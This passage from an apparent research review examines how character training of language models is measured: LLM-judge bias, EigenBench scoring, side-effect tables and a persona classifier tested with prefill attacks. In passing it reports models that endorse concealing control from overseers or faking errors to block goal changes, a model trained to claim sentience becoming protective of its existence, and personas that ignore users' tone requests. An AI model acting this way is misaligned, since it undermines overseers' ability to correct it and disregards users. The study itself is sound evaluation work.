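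There is a similar result from character training itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, fine-tuned five models to sound warmer and found that they made more factual errors than the originals. GPT-4o marked the answers. Two of the researchers marked a sample of 235 by the same criteria, and the team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

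κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

The two researchers agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.92. Kappa between the judge and each researcher was 0.81 and 0.73, so the judge was good, but not quite as good as a second person.

These kappas are for judgments of correctness, which the judge made with a reference answer. Warmth has no reference answer. Ibrahim and colleagues measured it with a separate metric, which compares the probabilities a small language model assigns to the text after openings such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". In the later version of the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), people also confirmed that the fine-tuned models' replies seemed warmer.

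The kappas also pool replies from the warm and the original models. A judge could agree well with people overall and still make more mistakes on one set of replies than on the other, which could distort a comparison between them.

### Easy pairs and close ones

Tests of trait judges have often been much easier. Moskvoretskii and colleagues asked two people to compare pairs of continuations, one that the judge had scored below 20 and one that it had scored above 70. Guessing would match the judge on 50% of pairs. The two people agreed with it on 93% and 97% of pairs for evil (28 and 29 of 30), 90% and 93% for sycophancy, 93% and 97% for impoliteness, and 87% and 86% for humour.

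The test shows that the judge can tell a very evil answer from a harmless one. An ablation may turn on a difference of five points, and success on the easy pairs says little about that. Suppose that people's impressions scatter randomly around the judge's scores, and that they agree with the judge on 95% of pairs that are 60 points apart. The difference between two impressions must then scatter around the judge's gap with a standard deviation of about 36 points. The same scatter gives these rates for closer pairs:

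| Gap between the judge's scores | Expected agreement with people |
|---|---|
| 60 | 95% |
| 40 | 86% |
| 20 | 71% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 5 | 55% |

An ablation compares averages, and over 200 replies per arm most of this scatter cancels out, so it is less damaging than the bottom row suggests. A bias towards one arm does not cancel out, and the easy pairs would almost never reveal it. If the judge scored one arm five points too high, the expected agreement on pairs 60 points apart would move from 95% to 93% or 96%, depending on which arm supplied the higher-scoring reply. With 30 pairs, a single changed answer moves the agreement rate by more than that.

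Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have systematic preferences about how a trait should appear, and they advise caution about fine-grained differences, which their main findings don't depend on. *Steering at the Source* also reports nearly perfect agreement on pairs, but it used only ten pairs per persona. Even agreement on all ten is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 69%.

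### A judge as a coarse filter

Geng and colleagues used their judge for a much simpler task, filtering replies. They compared how traits relate to one another in people's impressions of fictional characters and in a model's activations, which required replies that clearly expressed one end or the other of 385 trait scales, such as joyful to miserable. The judge, again GPT-4.1-mini, scored each reply from 0 at one end to 100 at the other. The team kept replies meant to express the low end if they scored below 30 and replies meant to express the high end if they scored at least 70, and discarded the rest.

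Their validation was more demanding, even though the judge's role was smaller. They sampled 100 replies from ten scales, including some with middling scores and some that the judge rated as showing the opposite of the intended trait. Four people read each reply without knowing its score or the intended trait, and could answer "hard to say". People saw the intended trait in 79% of the replies that the filter kept (precision). The filter kept 82% of the replies in which people saw the trait (recall) and 37% of those in which they did not.

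The same judge model produced both these figures and the much higher 93 to 97%. The traits and texts differed, and so did the test, since Geng and colleagues included unclear cases and let people mark them as unclear. People agreed with one another on only 76% of replies and with the judge on 73%, so much of the shortfall probably comes from ambiguous replies.

A filter can tolerate errors of this size. Geng and colleagues averaged activations over many replies, and people judged only 6% of the replies the filter kept to show the opposite trait. Tightening the thresholds to 20 and 80 also made little difference, since the resulting pattern of relations between traits correlated .998 with the original. An ablation doesn't have this tolerance, because its result is the judge's average score.

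### How agreement depends on the trait

A judge can still agree closely with experts when it is validated across the whole scale. *PERSONA* (2026) compares a judge with three experts on 200 replies that cover the range of trait expression, and finds an average correlation of .91. But a wide range of replies raises the correlation, just as a varied pool of models raises reliability. If the replies from two similar arms varied only 30% as much, with the same scatter between judge and expert ratings, the correlation would fall to about .55.

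How well a judge agrees with human raters also depends on the trait. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used steering of different strengths to produce 120 replies, 30 for each of four personas. For frustration, the judge's scores correlated .65 and .70 with those of two human raters, whose scores correlated .86 with each other. For refusal, the judge's correlations were .78 and .77, and the human raters' was .96. The judge's refusal scores also differed from the human scores by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. When two arms are compared, such an offset cancels out only if it is the same in both.

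Contreras found an even wider range of agreement. On single replies, the correlation between the average human rating and the average judge rating was .60 for Guardedness but only .14 for Deference. Each human average came from about three ratings, so noise explains part of the disagreement, and averaging over each model's replies improved agreement. Still, validating a judge on refusals does not show that it can also rate deference. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026), which scores the behaviour of users instead of models, likewise concludes that language models can score only some of its traits reliably. In that study, judges and people agreed more on the order of the scores than on how high they were.

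Human ratings are not always a good standard either. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) that researchers often define their criteria so loosely that the validity of the human labels is doubtful. They also cite evidence that judge models apply a different definition of a criterion from the one in the prompt, and that they fail to keep criteria such as fluency and relevance separate.

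In an ablation, this blurring could raise the gentleness score of whichever arm writes better. Researchers can check for this by asking the judge, in a separate request, to rate the same replies on a trait that the training should not affect, such as "methodical". If those scores rise as much as the gentleness scores, the judge is probably responding to general quality.

### Length, position and self-preference

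*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews the evidence on judges' biases. Judges tend to favour longer answers, more strongly than people do. They can favour an answer because of its position in a pair, and they favour their own output. Rich formatting also affects their judgements, as it does people's. Any of these biases could produce a difference in scores between two arms that show a trait equally.

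The most obvious risk in Open Character Training is that answer length affects the judge's ratings. In the example about the dying grandfather, the reply after the full pipeline was shorter than the reply after distillation alone. If that is typical, a judge that rewards length would favour the distillation-only arm and hide a real contribution from the introspection stage. In the warmth study, the warm models' answers averaged 734 characters and the originals' 877. A judge that gave one extra point for every 30 characters would rate the originals almost five points higher because of that 143-character gap.

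In that study, the judge was instructed to mark an answer correct if any part of it matched the right answer, which may have added to the problem by giving longer answers more chances to match. Ibrahim and colleagues controlled for length in their regression, and the estimated increase in errors fell only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.0 percentage points. Controlling for length is riskier with a trait score. If training makes a model gentler partly by teaching it to say less, the adjustment removes some of the effect the ablation is meant to measure.

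Position bias arises only when the judge compares two replies side by side. Suppose the two arms are equally gentle, and the judge picks whichever reply comes first in 14.7% of pairs and otherwise favours each arm equally often. If the researcher always puts the full-pipeline reply first, that arm wins about 57% of the comparisons. Showing every pair in both orders brings that arm's win rate back to 50%.

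Swapping the order works because the two replies stay the same while their position changes. The other biases are harder to remove because they depend on the replies themselves. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a judge's verdicts alone cannot identify such biases. Long replies might score higher because the judge favors length or because they really are gentler, and the scores would look the same either way. Separating these explanations requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or versions of the same reply edited to different lengths.

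Self-preference could lead a judge model to give higher ratings to the arm whose style is closest to its own. If GLM 4.5 Air, the teacher in Open Character Training, also gave the 0 to 100 ratings, it might rate the distillation-only arm higher for reasons unrelated to the trait. The full-pipeline arm is then trained on its own writing, so its style may have drifted away from GLM's.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses gpt-oss-20b to score 53 traits in two models, one of which is gpt-oss-20b itself. The researchers compared this judge with GPT-4.1-mini on three traits and found similar results. Both judges scored replies from a third model, to keep self-grading out of the comparison. This is a sensible check, but it cannot show whether gpt-oss-20b gives its own replies inflated scores.

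### Changing the judge

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers the same and changed only the judge. The judges were four Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. Three of the datasets contain pairs of answers with a known or majority verdict: 419 deliberately tricky pairs (LLMBar), 894 from a broad range of tasks (PandaLM) and 1,997 from people's votes in Chatbot Arena. The fourth contains 200 technical answers with three possible grades. None of these tasks involves rating a trait, so the exact figures may not carry over to trait ratings.

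Newer or larger judges were not reliably more accurate. On LLMBar, the smallest Qwen model was 46% accurate and the next was 62% accurate. The difference between these two models was significant on both LLMBar and the Arena data, but no other difference between neighbouring models was significant after correction for multiple tests. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen model was slightly less accurate than the smallest (77% against 78%). When two other models were included for reference, a different judge was the most accurate on each of the three sets of pairs.

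The better judges were less biased, but they still showed some bias. On LLMBar, the smallest Qwen model changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and the latest MiniMax model changed 14.7%. The team also measured bias towards length by adding harmless padding to answers. Their index of this bias was 0.55 for the smallest Qwen model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

Researchers should score every arm of an ablation with the same judge model, version and prompt. If a provider retires the judge halfway through a project, they should rescore the old replies with its replacement rather than compare scores from two different judges.

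### Panels and shared errors

Taking a vote among several judges adds little accuracy when their errors are strongly correlated. If each of five judges is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. With a correlation of .7 between errors, that falls to 71%, according to the statistical model that Yang and colleagues fitted to their juries. When they sampled the same judge repeatedly on LLMBar, the correlation between errors was .94 to .97 for the Qwen models and .66 to .71 for MiniMax. In their experiment, the smallest Qwen model scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

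Mixing different models helps more, but less than one would hope. A common way to express this is the effective number of independent votes,

effective votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. However many judges join the panel, this number cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of .39 among nine judges, which gives 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51, and changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

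A panel of judges can still be worth using. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to label products for online shops. It estimated that they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed each individual judge. Errors correlated .53 within a model family and .34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt for an existing judge.

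The gain from using a panel is probably smaller in a character ablation, because averaging over hundreds of replies already removes most of the random error, which is what a panel reduces best. Neither kind of averaging removes a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for longer replies. Judges that all agree may also share a view of what a good assistant sounds like, which could be why self-reported responsiveness matched judges' ratings better than people's. A panel is more useful for showing when a result depends on the choice of judge, as when one judge finds a difference of eight points between the arms and two others find none.

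### Human ratings from both arms

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction that suits one model's answers may not suit the other's. As with misread trait choices, the main danger is that the judge's accuracy differs between the arms. Researchers can estimate this bias by having people label samples from both arms, according to *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026).

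This takes more human ratings than most validations of trait judges have collected. Under the assumptions behind the table above, the difference between a person's rating of a single reply and the judge's has a standard deviation of about 26 points. To estimate the difference in bias between two arms with a standard error of 2.5 points, researchers would need human ratings for a little over 200 replies from each arm. Even then, they could only just distinguish a five-point difference in bias from zero. With that many human ratings, they could also compare the arms directly and use the judge's scores as a secondary measure.

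## Eleven trained characters judged against eleven constitutions

Training a model to be gentle might also make it flatter its users, and a judge that rates only gentleness would miss this. Kumar, Sutradhar and colleagues (2026) looked for such side effects in *Side Effects of Character Training*, a paper for the pluralistic alignment workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference. They took eleven versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, each trained on one constitution from Open Character Training, and scored every version against all eleven constitutions. They also scored the loving model at several points during its training, so part of the study is a stage-by-stage ablation.

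### How EigenBench works

The scores come from a method introduced in *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the side-effects paper. The method needs a constitution, a set of scenarios and a group of models that answer the scenarios and judge one another's answers.

In each comparison, two models answer the same scenario without being told that anyone will judge them. A third model, picked at random, reads the constitution and writes a short reflection on how well each answer fits it. It then chooses the better answer or declares a tie, without being told which models wrote them. It also judges the pair in the opposite order, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie. In a test of five small commercial models, roughly 20% of verdicts depended on the order even after the judge had written its reflections.

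EigenBench then fits a Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. Each model j gets a list of numbers v_j that describes its answers, and each judge i gets a list u_i that describes what it looks for, so judges can interpret the same constitution differently. The strength of model j in the eyes of judge i is s_ij = exp(u_i · v_j), and

P(i prefers j to k) = s_ij / (s_ij + s_ik + λ_i √(s_ij s_ik)),

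where λ_i reflects how readily judge i declares a tie.

From these strengths, the method computes T_ij, the probability that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best in the whole group. A model's score t_j is the average of these probabilities over all judges, weighted by the judges' own scores:

t_j = Σ t_i T_ij.

The definition is circular, but requiring the scores to add up to 1 leaves exactly one solution. The calculation starts with equal weights and repeats until the scores stop changing. Chang and colleagues justify the weighting by assuming that a model that fits a constitution well is also a better judge of whether other models fit it.

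Finally, the scores become Elo points:

Elo_j = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(N t_j),

where N is the number of models. A model with an equal share of the judges' trust gets 1500, and a model with four times the share of another scores 241 points more.

Ties shrink the differences between scores. Suppose one of fifteen models wins four times as often as it loses against each of the others, which are equally strong. Its lead is 241 points if the judges never declare ties, but the formula gives only 120 if they declare a tie in half of the comparisons between equal models. A small gain may therefore mean that the scenarios rarely revealed the trait, so points on one constitution are not strictly comparable with points on another.

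### Checks on the method

Chang and colleagues compared the models' judgments of kindness with those of seven people. From each judge's verdicts, they derived a list of how much that judge trusts each model. The average distance between two lists was 0.313, both between two people and between a person and a model, which suggests that models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. But the published formula for people includes each person's zero distance from themselves, and without those zeros the average would be about 0.37. Noise probably accounts for part of that distance, because each person judged only about fifty scenarios.

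In another test, fifteen models judged one another's answers to difficult science questions without seeing the correct answers. The resulting ranking was close to the models' true ranking (a Kendall correlation of 0.77, where 1 means an identical order). On science questions, though, a model that answers well probably also judges well, and Chang and colleagues doubt that this holds for every trait. They expect kind models to judge kindness better, but they don't expect plain-spoken models to judge plain speaking better.

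EigenBench also applies its method to character training. Against the loving constitution, the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 1426 and the version trained on that constitution scored 1573. Three other models without character training scored between 1434 and 1468, so the method clearly detected the effect of the whole training pipeline on this persona.

### The table of trained characters

Kumar and colleagues put fifteen models in the group: the eleven trained versions, the original Qwen, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scenarios were 200 moral dilemmas from AIRiskDilemmas, a synthetic collection about choices an AI system might face. They ran EigenBench once for each constitution and reported each trained model's score as a change from the original Qwen's score.

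The result is a table with a row for each of the eleven constitutions used in judging and a column for each of the eleven used in training. The diagonal cells show whether training on a constitution raised the score on that constitution. The other 110 cells show side effects. They also help test discriminant validity, since the model trained to be sarcastic should score highest on sarcasm. If another model scores higher, either its training also made it more sarcastic or the measure confuses sarcasm with another trait, and the table alone cannot show which.

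The diagonal gain averaged 156 points, which means about two and a half times the original model's share of trust. The largest gains were for sycophancy (+241), humour (+226) and mathematics (+223), and the smallest was for goodness (+15), the constitution behind the flourishing persona.

The paper's main text describes the trained models as products of the whole pipeline, but according to its appendix, the table uses checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the end of distillation. If the appendix is correct, the average gain of 156 points comes from the distillation stage alone.

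### Why goodness hardly rose

Every model trained on another constitution scored below the original Qwen on goodness. Kumar and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is saturation. Qwen's developers had already trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest, so more training had little room to improve it and could easily make it worse.

This is a ceiling effect, in which scores that are already high have little room to rise. Elo scores have no maximum, so the limit must come from either the model or the judges. If the teacher's answers on goodness were much like Qwen's own, the model had little to learn, and the small gain is accurate. If the model did improve but the judges could not distinguish good answers from better ones, the small gain understates the improvement. This second explanation is unlikely if the three commercial models scored well above the original Qwen on goodness,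 because that would show the judges could recognise better answers than Qwen's.

The losses in the rest of the row may have little to do with the individual personas. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) built a similar table for 24 traits and three models. As a control, they fine-tuned each model on data designed to bring out no particular trait. This training still shifted the traits of Qwen 3.5 9B by about half the size of a typical side effect, and made it less caring toward the user.

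The side effects of training Qwen 3.5 on specific traits also moved it, on average, towards its base model, the version before any training as an assistant. Across the 24 traits, these average shifts correlated .88 with the differences between the assistant and the base model. Fine-tuning on any content may therefore undo some of the assistant training. Kumar and colleagues could test this by adding a column for a model trained on neutral answers. If that model lost as much goodness as the others, the personas would not be causing the losses.

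Even the loving model scored lower on goodness, and the goodness model scored lower on loving. The two constitutions conflict in places, since the goodness constitution favours honesty "even when difficult to hear" while the loving one favours answers that avoid harshness. But ValueArena (2026), a public leaderboard that uses EigenBench, reports that loving and goodness scores tend to rise and fall together in its runs, so the relation between them seems unsettled.

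### Sarcasm scored as misalignment

The most surprising result is in the misalignment row, where the sarcastic model gained 140 points, more than the 115 gained by the model trained on the misaligned constitution. The misaligned model was also among the top scorers on sarcasm (+52). Kumar and colleagues conclude that an apparently harmless trait generalised into a harmful one.

Their examples suggest that the judges sometimes took irony literally. In one dilemma, another AI offers to hide from city officials how much control the model has gained over traffic signals. The sarcastic model replies "Oh yes!" and then mocks the idea of becoming "an autonomous traffic dictator". The judge treated this reply as a preference for harm through concealment and manipulation, though most readers would see it as an objection to the concealment.

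In another dilemma, the model could fake technical problems to stop a change to another AI's goals. The sarcastic model told the user to "fabricate errors all you want" and asked what could possibly go wrong. The judge decided that this "explicitly advocates" manipulation, but the phrase it quoted as evidence, "fabricate technical issues", comes from the dilemma, not the reply.

Still, the judges can't have treated all sarcasm as malice. When Kumar and colleagues gave the original Qwen the sarcastic constitution as a system prompt, it scored high on sarcasm but not on misalignment. They explain that the judges recognised the prompted sarcasm as a performance. The trained model's sarcasm may be harsher, and some of that harshness would count as misalignment under the misalignment constitution, which includes encouraging cynical and callous views. But the same constitution also specifies malice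 hidden behind a friendly manner, and open mockery fits that description poorly.

A further experiment suggests some confusion between misalignment and sarcasm. Kumar and colleagues scored three versions of Qwen 2.5 32B that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice. All three scored higher than the original on misalignment, as expected, but also on sarcasm. Harmful advice need not be sarcastic, so the judges may have responded partly to a general impression that the answers were bad.

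*Context Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment that fine-tuned the same eleven personas further on harmful data and counted seriously misaligned replies. It found that sarcasm training made Llama 3.1 8B far more susceptible to the harmful data, but in Qwen 2.5 7B, the model in the table, every persona made the model less susceptible. These results don't support a harmful effect of sarcasm in Qwen, though they measure susceptibility to later training rather than existing misalignment.

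Part of the 140 points therefore probably reflects misread irony, although a smaller real effect is quite possible. To separate the two, researchers could rewrite the sarcastic answers in plain language, keep their recommendations and have the same judges compare them again. If the misalignment score disappeared, the judges would have been reacting to the tone.

Hunter and colleagues found real side effects. Training for cooperation made all three of their models more willing to help with harmful requests, and training a model to claim sentience made it more protective of its own existence. They wrote separate questions for each trait and removed those whose answers also scored on several unintended traits, so confusion between traits is less likely than in a table where every constitution uses the same dilemmas.

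### Trust weights for a malign constitution

Weighting judges by their own scores is hard to justify when the constitution describes malice. The models that fit it best receive the most weight, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned model may not be a good judge of anything. It might not follow the instruction to judge. They included commercial models partly to ensure that some judges were competent, but these models would presumably receive little weight because their answers are not malicious.

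But the weights can't explain the whole result. The sarcastic model's 140-point lead gives it about 2.2 times the original Qwen's weight, and the misaligned model's 115-point lead gives it about 1.9 times. If the other thirteen models all had the original Qwen's weight, these two would hold 24% of the total, compared with 13% under equal weighting. It is also unclear how much the weights affect the published scores, because according to the paper's appendix, the ranking is based on a single summary of the fitted strengths.

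Kumar and colleagues suggest weighting all judges equally for such constitutions. But twelve of the fifteen judges would still be versions of one small model, and they may favour one another's style. Chang and colleagues tested an extreme version of this problem by instructing some models to use a secret word and to favour answers that contained it. Adding more of these models raised their scores but hardly changed the ranking of the others. Using only the commercial models as judges would be simpler and safer.

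### Moral dilemmas as a test of character

The dilemmas suit goodness and misalignment, since many of them involve a choice about whether to deceive someone or break a rule. They suit the loving constitution less well. In the published examples, the model decides how an AI system should act and no distressed user asks for comfort, so the model has little reason to validate anyone's feelings. Kumar and colleagues name poetry and mathematics as other traits that the dilemmas may not bring out.

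Yet the model trained to be mathematical had one of the largest gains. Presumably it brought mathematics into moral questions where an ordinary assistant would not, which made it easy to recognise. Under its constitution, the model should offer mathematical insights only where they are relevant, so part of the gain could come from showing the trait too often.

The choice of scenarios can change scores considerably, even for a trait as general as kindness. When Chang and colleagues replaced questions from Reddit with prompts volunteers had written for a chatbot, Grok 4's score rose by 91 points and GPT-4.1's fell by 75. These shifts are as large as many of the differences an ablation would look for. Hunter and colleagues avoided part of the problem by having the judge first decide whether each reply gave any evidence about the trait, then discarding the replies that gave none.

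### Prompted and trained characters

Researchers often use a prompted model as an easier substitute for a trained one. Kumar and colleagues tested this substitute by building the same table with the original Qwen, giving it each constitution as a system prompt. The prompts worked well for humour, nonchalance, poetry and sarcasm, but had much less effect for loving, misalignment and mathematics. The mathematical prompt lowered the mathematics score by 26 points, while training raised it by 223.

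The misaligned prompt even raised the model's score on goodness. In one example, the model had to decide whether to use an algorithm built on data collected without consent. Despite its instructions to cause harm, it recommended working with the original researchers to get consent. The high score was therefore accurate, but the prompt had not made the model misaligned.

Prompts may work better in other models. In Chang and colleagues' test with Llama, the loving prompt scored 1579, slightly above the trained version's 1573. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* found that Gemma models took on a trained character much more readily than Qwen models did, although both followed a prompted constitution easily. A table based on Qwen alone may therefore be a poor guide to how prompting and training compare in general. Hunter and colleagues found that the side effects of prompting had a correlation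 of .58 with those of fine-tuning on example answers, so prompting roughly predicts the side effects of training.

Kumar and colleagues also combined the two by giving the loving, sarcastic and misaligned models each of the three constitutions as a prompt. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from training and how much from the prompt:

training share = variation between trained models / (variation between trained models + variation between prompts).

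The training share was 78.5% overall. It was 95.2% for scores on the loving constitution, 71.2% for sarcasm and 42.6% for misalignment. The paper concludes that a model trained to be loving resists harmful prompts, and that a loving prompt can remove most of the character of a model trained to be misaligned.

The percentages do not establish this, because each one describes scores on a constitution, not the stability of the model trained on it. The 95.2% means that loving scores depended mostly on which of the three trained models was answering. The calculation also leaves out interactions, in which a prompt's effect depends on the model that receives it, as when a loving prompt transforms the misaligned model but barely affects the loving one. The scores for the nine combinations support the paper's conclusion better than the percentages do.

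### The loving constitution stage by stage

For the ablation, Kumar and colleagues scored the original Qwen and checkpoints from both stages of training on the loving constitution. The original scored far below all the trained checkpoints, and much of the gain came during distillation. Some checkpoints from partway through distillation matched or exceeded the final distillation checkpoint. The final introspection checkpoint scored highest.

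This is fairly good evidence that distillation makes Qwen's answers more loving, at least as these judges read the constitution. The evidence that introspection adds to the effect is weaker. If six trained checkpoints had identical true scores, the last would still score highest one time in six by chance. Scores also rose and fell during distillation, which gives a rough idea of how much they can vary without a change of method. That variation may reflect noise or real changes as training continued, but a later gain should clearly exceed it before being credited to introspection.

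Introspection could also raise the score by teaching the model the constitution's wording, because the model's reflections tend to restate the constitution that the judges are given. An answer that repeats phrases such as "gently" and "shared human experiences" may seem to fit better even if a user would find it no more caring. To check this, people who have not seen the constitution could compare answers from the two stages.

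Distillation raised the model's score on loving but lowered its score on goodness, and checkpoints from the two stages had different patterns of side effects. An ablation that measured only lovingness would have missed these changes. Some of the loss in goodness might occur with any constitution, so the same caution about neutral training applies here.

### What the error bars cover

Kumar and colleagues calculated their error bars by bootstrapping, drawing 100 new samples from the recorded judgments with replacement and fitting the model again to each. The spread shows how much a score might vary if the same models judged the same kinds of answers again. For the loving checkpoints, the caption describes the bars both as 95% intervals and as standard deviations. A 95% interval normally extends about two standard deviations either way, so whether two checkpoints clearly differ can depend on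 which description is correct.

The resampling treats each judgment as independent, which probably makes the error bars too short. Chang and colleagues save effort by asking a judge to give a separate verdict on every criterion in the constitution in a single reply. If Kumar and colleagues did the same, ten recorded judgments could come from one reading of one pair of answers. With a correlation of .5 among those ten, the true standard error would be about 2.3 times the one calculated by assuming independence.

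Judgments of the same dilemma are also all affected by its peculiarities. ValueArena warns that its own intervals are too narrow when there are few scenarios, because resampling the judgments doesn't remove the advantage a dilemma may happen to give one model. Resampling whole dilemmas, with all their judgments, would deal with both problems without new data.

The table has one trained model for each constitution, and the stage-by-stage comparison follows a single training run. Resampling the judgments therefore can't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. Even narrow error bars would describe only these models, and in a second run the introspection stage might not score higher than distillation.

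## A persona classifier applied to chat replies and to agents' emails

In Open Character Training, the main evidence that the introspection stage adds anything comes from a trained classifier. The classifier only predicts the most likely persona for each reply, without interpreting a rubric or constitution as a judge model would.

### Building the classifier

Maiya and colleagues started from ModernBERT, a small language model typically used to classify text. Their examples were replies to 500 user prompts that were not used in character training. Each persona answered every prompt in four ways, with a system prompt, with activation steering, after distillation alone and after the full pipeline. With eleven personas, this produced about 22,000 replies per base model. The team trained a separate classifier for each base model because the same persona looked different in Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

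This design is sensible for an ablation because every persona answered the same prompts, so the classifier can't identify a reply's source from its topic. The classifier was also trained on examples from both arms, so its training covers each equally well.

The score is F1, which Biskupski and Kleber also used to test judge models. Here each persona gets its own F1. For the loving persona, precision is the share of replies labelled "loving" that the loving model really wrote, and recall is the share of the loving model's replies that receive the label. Then

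F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the loving model writes 100 replies and the classifier labels 120 replies "loving", 90 of them correctly, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.82. Averaging F1 over the personas gives a single score for each arm. Random guessing among eleven personas would score about 0.09.

### The prefill test

To compare the two arms, the team tried to make each model break character. The original model, which had no character training, wrote the first reply. The user then asked, "Tell me more", and the model from one of the two arms wrote the next reply. Researchers call this a prefill attack because the model's earlier turn was filled in for it. A model with a weak persona might continue in the ordinary assistant's voice.

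| Base model | F1, distillation only | F1, full pipeline | Replies out of character, distillation only | Replies out of character, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 29% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 47% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 22% | 6% |

The last two columns illustrate what the F1 scores could mean. The classifier has no label for an ordinary assistant, so it must assign a reply in that voice to one of the eleven personas. The percentages assume that every model slips out of character equally often, the classifier labels all of those replies "flourishing", and it makes no other mistakes. Under these assumptions, Llama's F1 of 0.79 means that 29% of replies were out of character. The flourishing persona would then have an F1 of only 0.41, even with all its own replies labelled correctly, because so many of the other models' replies would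 carry its label. A low score for one persona may therefore be caused by the other ten models' replies.

Maiya and colleagues give no error bars for these scores. If they used all 500 prompts, each score is based on 5,500 replies, and the random error from sampling replies is probably below 0.01. They trained each persona only once per base model, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Still, the gain appears in all three base models and is an average over eleven personas, so a single unusual training run is unlikely to explain it.

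The cause of the gain is less certain. Distillation uses single exchanges, while the introspection data include ten-turn conversations in which the model stays in character throughout. The prefill test scores a second turn, and only the full-pipeline arm was trained on later turns. Its advantage could therefore come mostly from multi-turn training rather than from reflecting on its own character. A third arm that continued distillation with ordinary ten-turn conversations in character would distinguish these two explanations.

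### Instructions to drop the persona

In a second test, the team added one of eight instructions to each prompt, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." The full pipeline again scored higher than distillation alone, and both scored higher on average than prompting or steering. Maiya and colleagues interpret this as depth of character, since telling the assistant to stop acting should make no difference if training has changed what it is like by default.

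That reasoning works for an instruction such as "Only respond in a way that feels most like you". It is less convincing for "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style", a reasonable request that a considerate assistant would follow. A sarcastic model that stays sarcastic after this request scores high for ignoring the user. Reporting results separately for each of the eight instructions would show how much of the apparent depth comes from models disobeying the instruction.

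### Recognisable wording

F1 measures how easily a classifier can tell a persona from ten others, not how strongly the model has the trait. A catchphrase would be enough for the classifier to recognize a persona. When asked what it likes to talk about with humans, the sarcastic Llama begins with "Oh, you know" after distillation and "Oh yes" after the full pipeline. The sarcastic Qwen also begins with "Oh yes!" in the dilemma about traffic signals. F1 would rise even if the introspection stage only made such openings more frequent.

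Classifiers can be very accurate with clues of this kind. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained one to tell which of five chat models had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Shuffling the words of each text barely lowered the accuracy, so much of the information was in word choice. The first token of a reply was enough for about 50% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

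But accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the texts, so both content and wording carried information. Researchers could run the same check on personas by having a model paraphrase the replies from both arms in plain language, then training a new classifier on the results. If the advantage of the full pipeline disappeared, it probably came from phrasing. This test would be harsh for the sarcastic and poetic personas, where phrasing is most of the trait, but fair for the loving and flourishing ones.

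Moehlert's replication rewarded recognisability directly. Moehlert trained a reward model to distinguish the teacher's in-character answers from the student's plain ones, then used reinforcement learning to make a sycophantic Llama score well on it. The Llama ended up giving short replies with repetitive openings such as "A bold ...". Moehlert concluded that the reward model was classifying style instead of evaluating character. The Open Character Training models were not trained to score well on the persona classifier, so the pressure on them was weaker, but their distillation stage used the same kind of contrast between teacher and student.

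Habits that the pipeline gives to every persona can't raise the score, because they don't help tell the personas apart. *Persona Cartography* (2026) shows that such habits exist. It used a modified version of the pipeline to train Llama 3.1 8B on a constitution that told it not to vary on any of the Big Five traits. This supposedly neutral training changed how often the model apologised when a user wrongly objected to its answer, by almost as much as training for agreeableness did. An eleven-way classifier avoids false positives from such shared habits, but it also can't detect them.

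Maiya and colleagues also had GLM 4.5 Air compare the two arms' replies for coherence, given the desired traits. The full pipeline won 77% of comparisons for Llama, 75% for Qwen and 88% for Gemma. This is some evidence that the models weren't merely repeating stock phrases, which would often fit the prompt badly. However, the judge was also the model that had taught the students, and coherence is a different quality from depth of character. Lambert, one of the researchers, has written that the classifier method "needs more investment".

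### The same models writing emails

All of these tests score chat replies, the kind of text the models were trained to write. In May 2026, an independent replication applied the same classifiers to emails that the models wrote while working as agents. It used the published models for ten of the eleven personas, leaving out the misaligned one because access was restricted.

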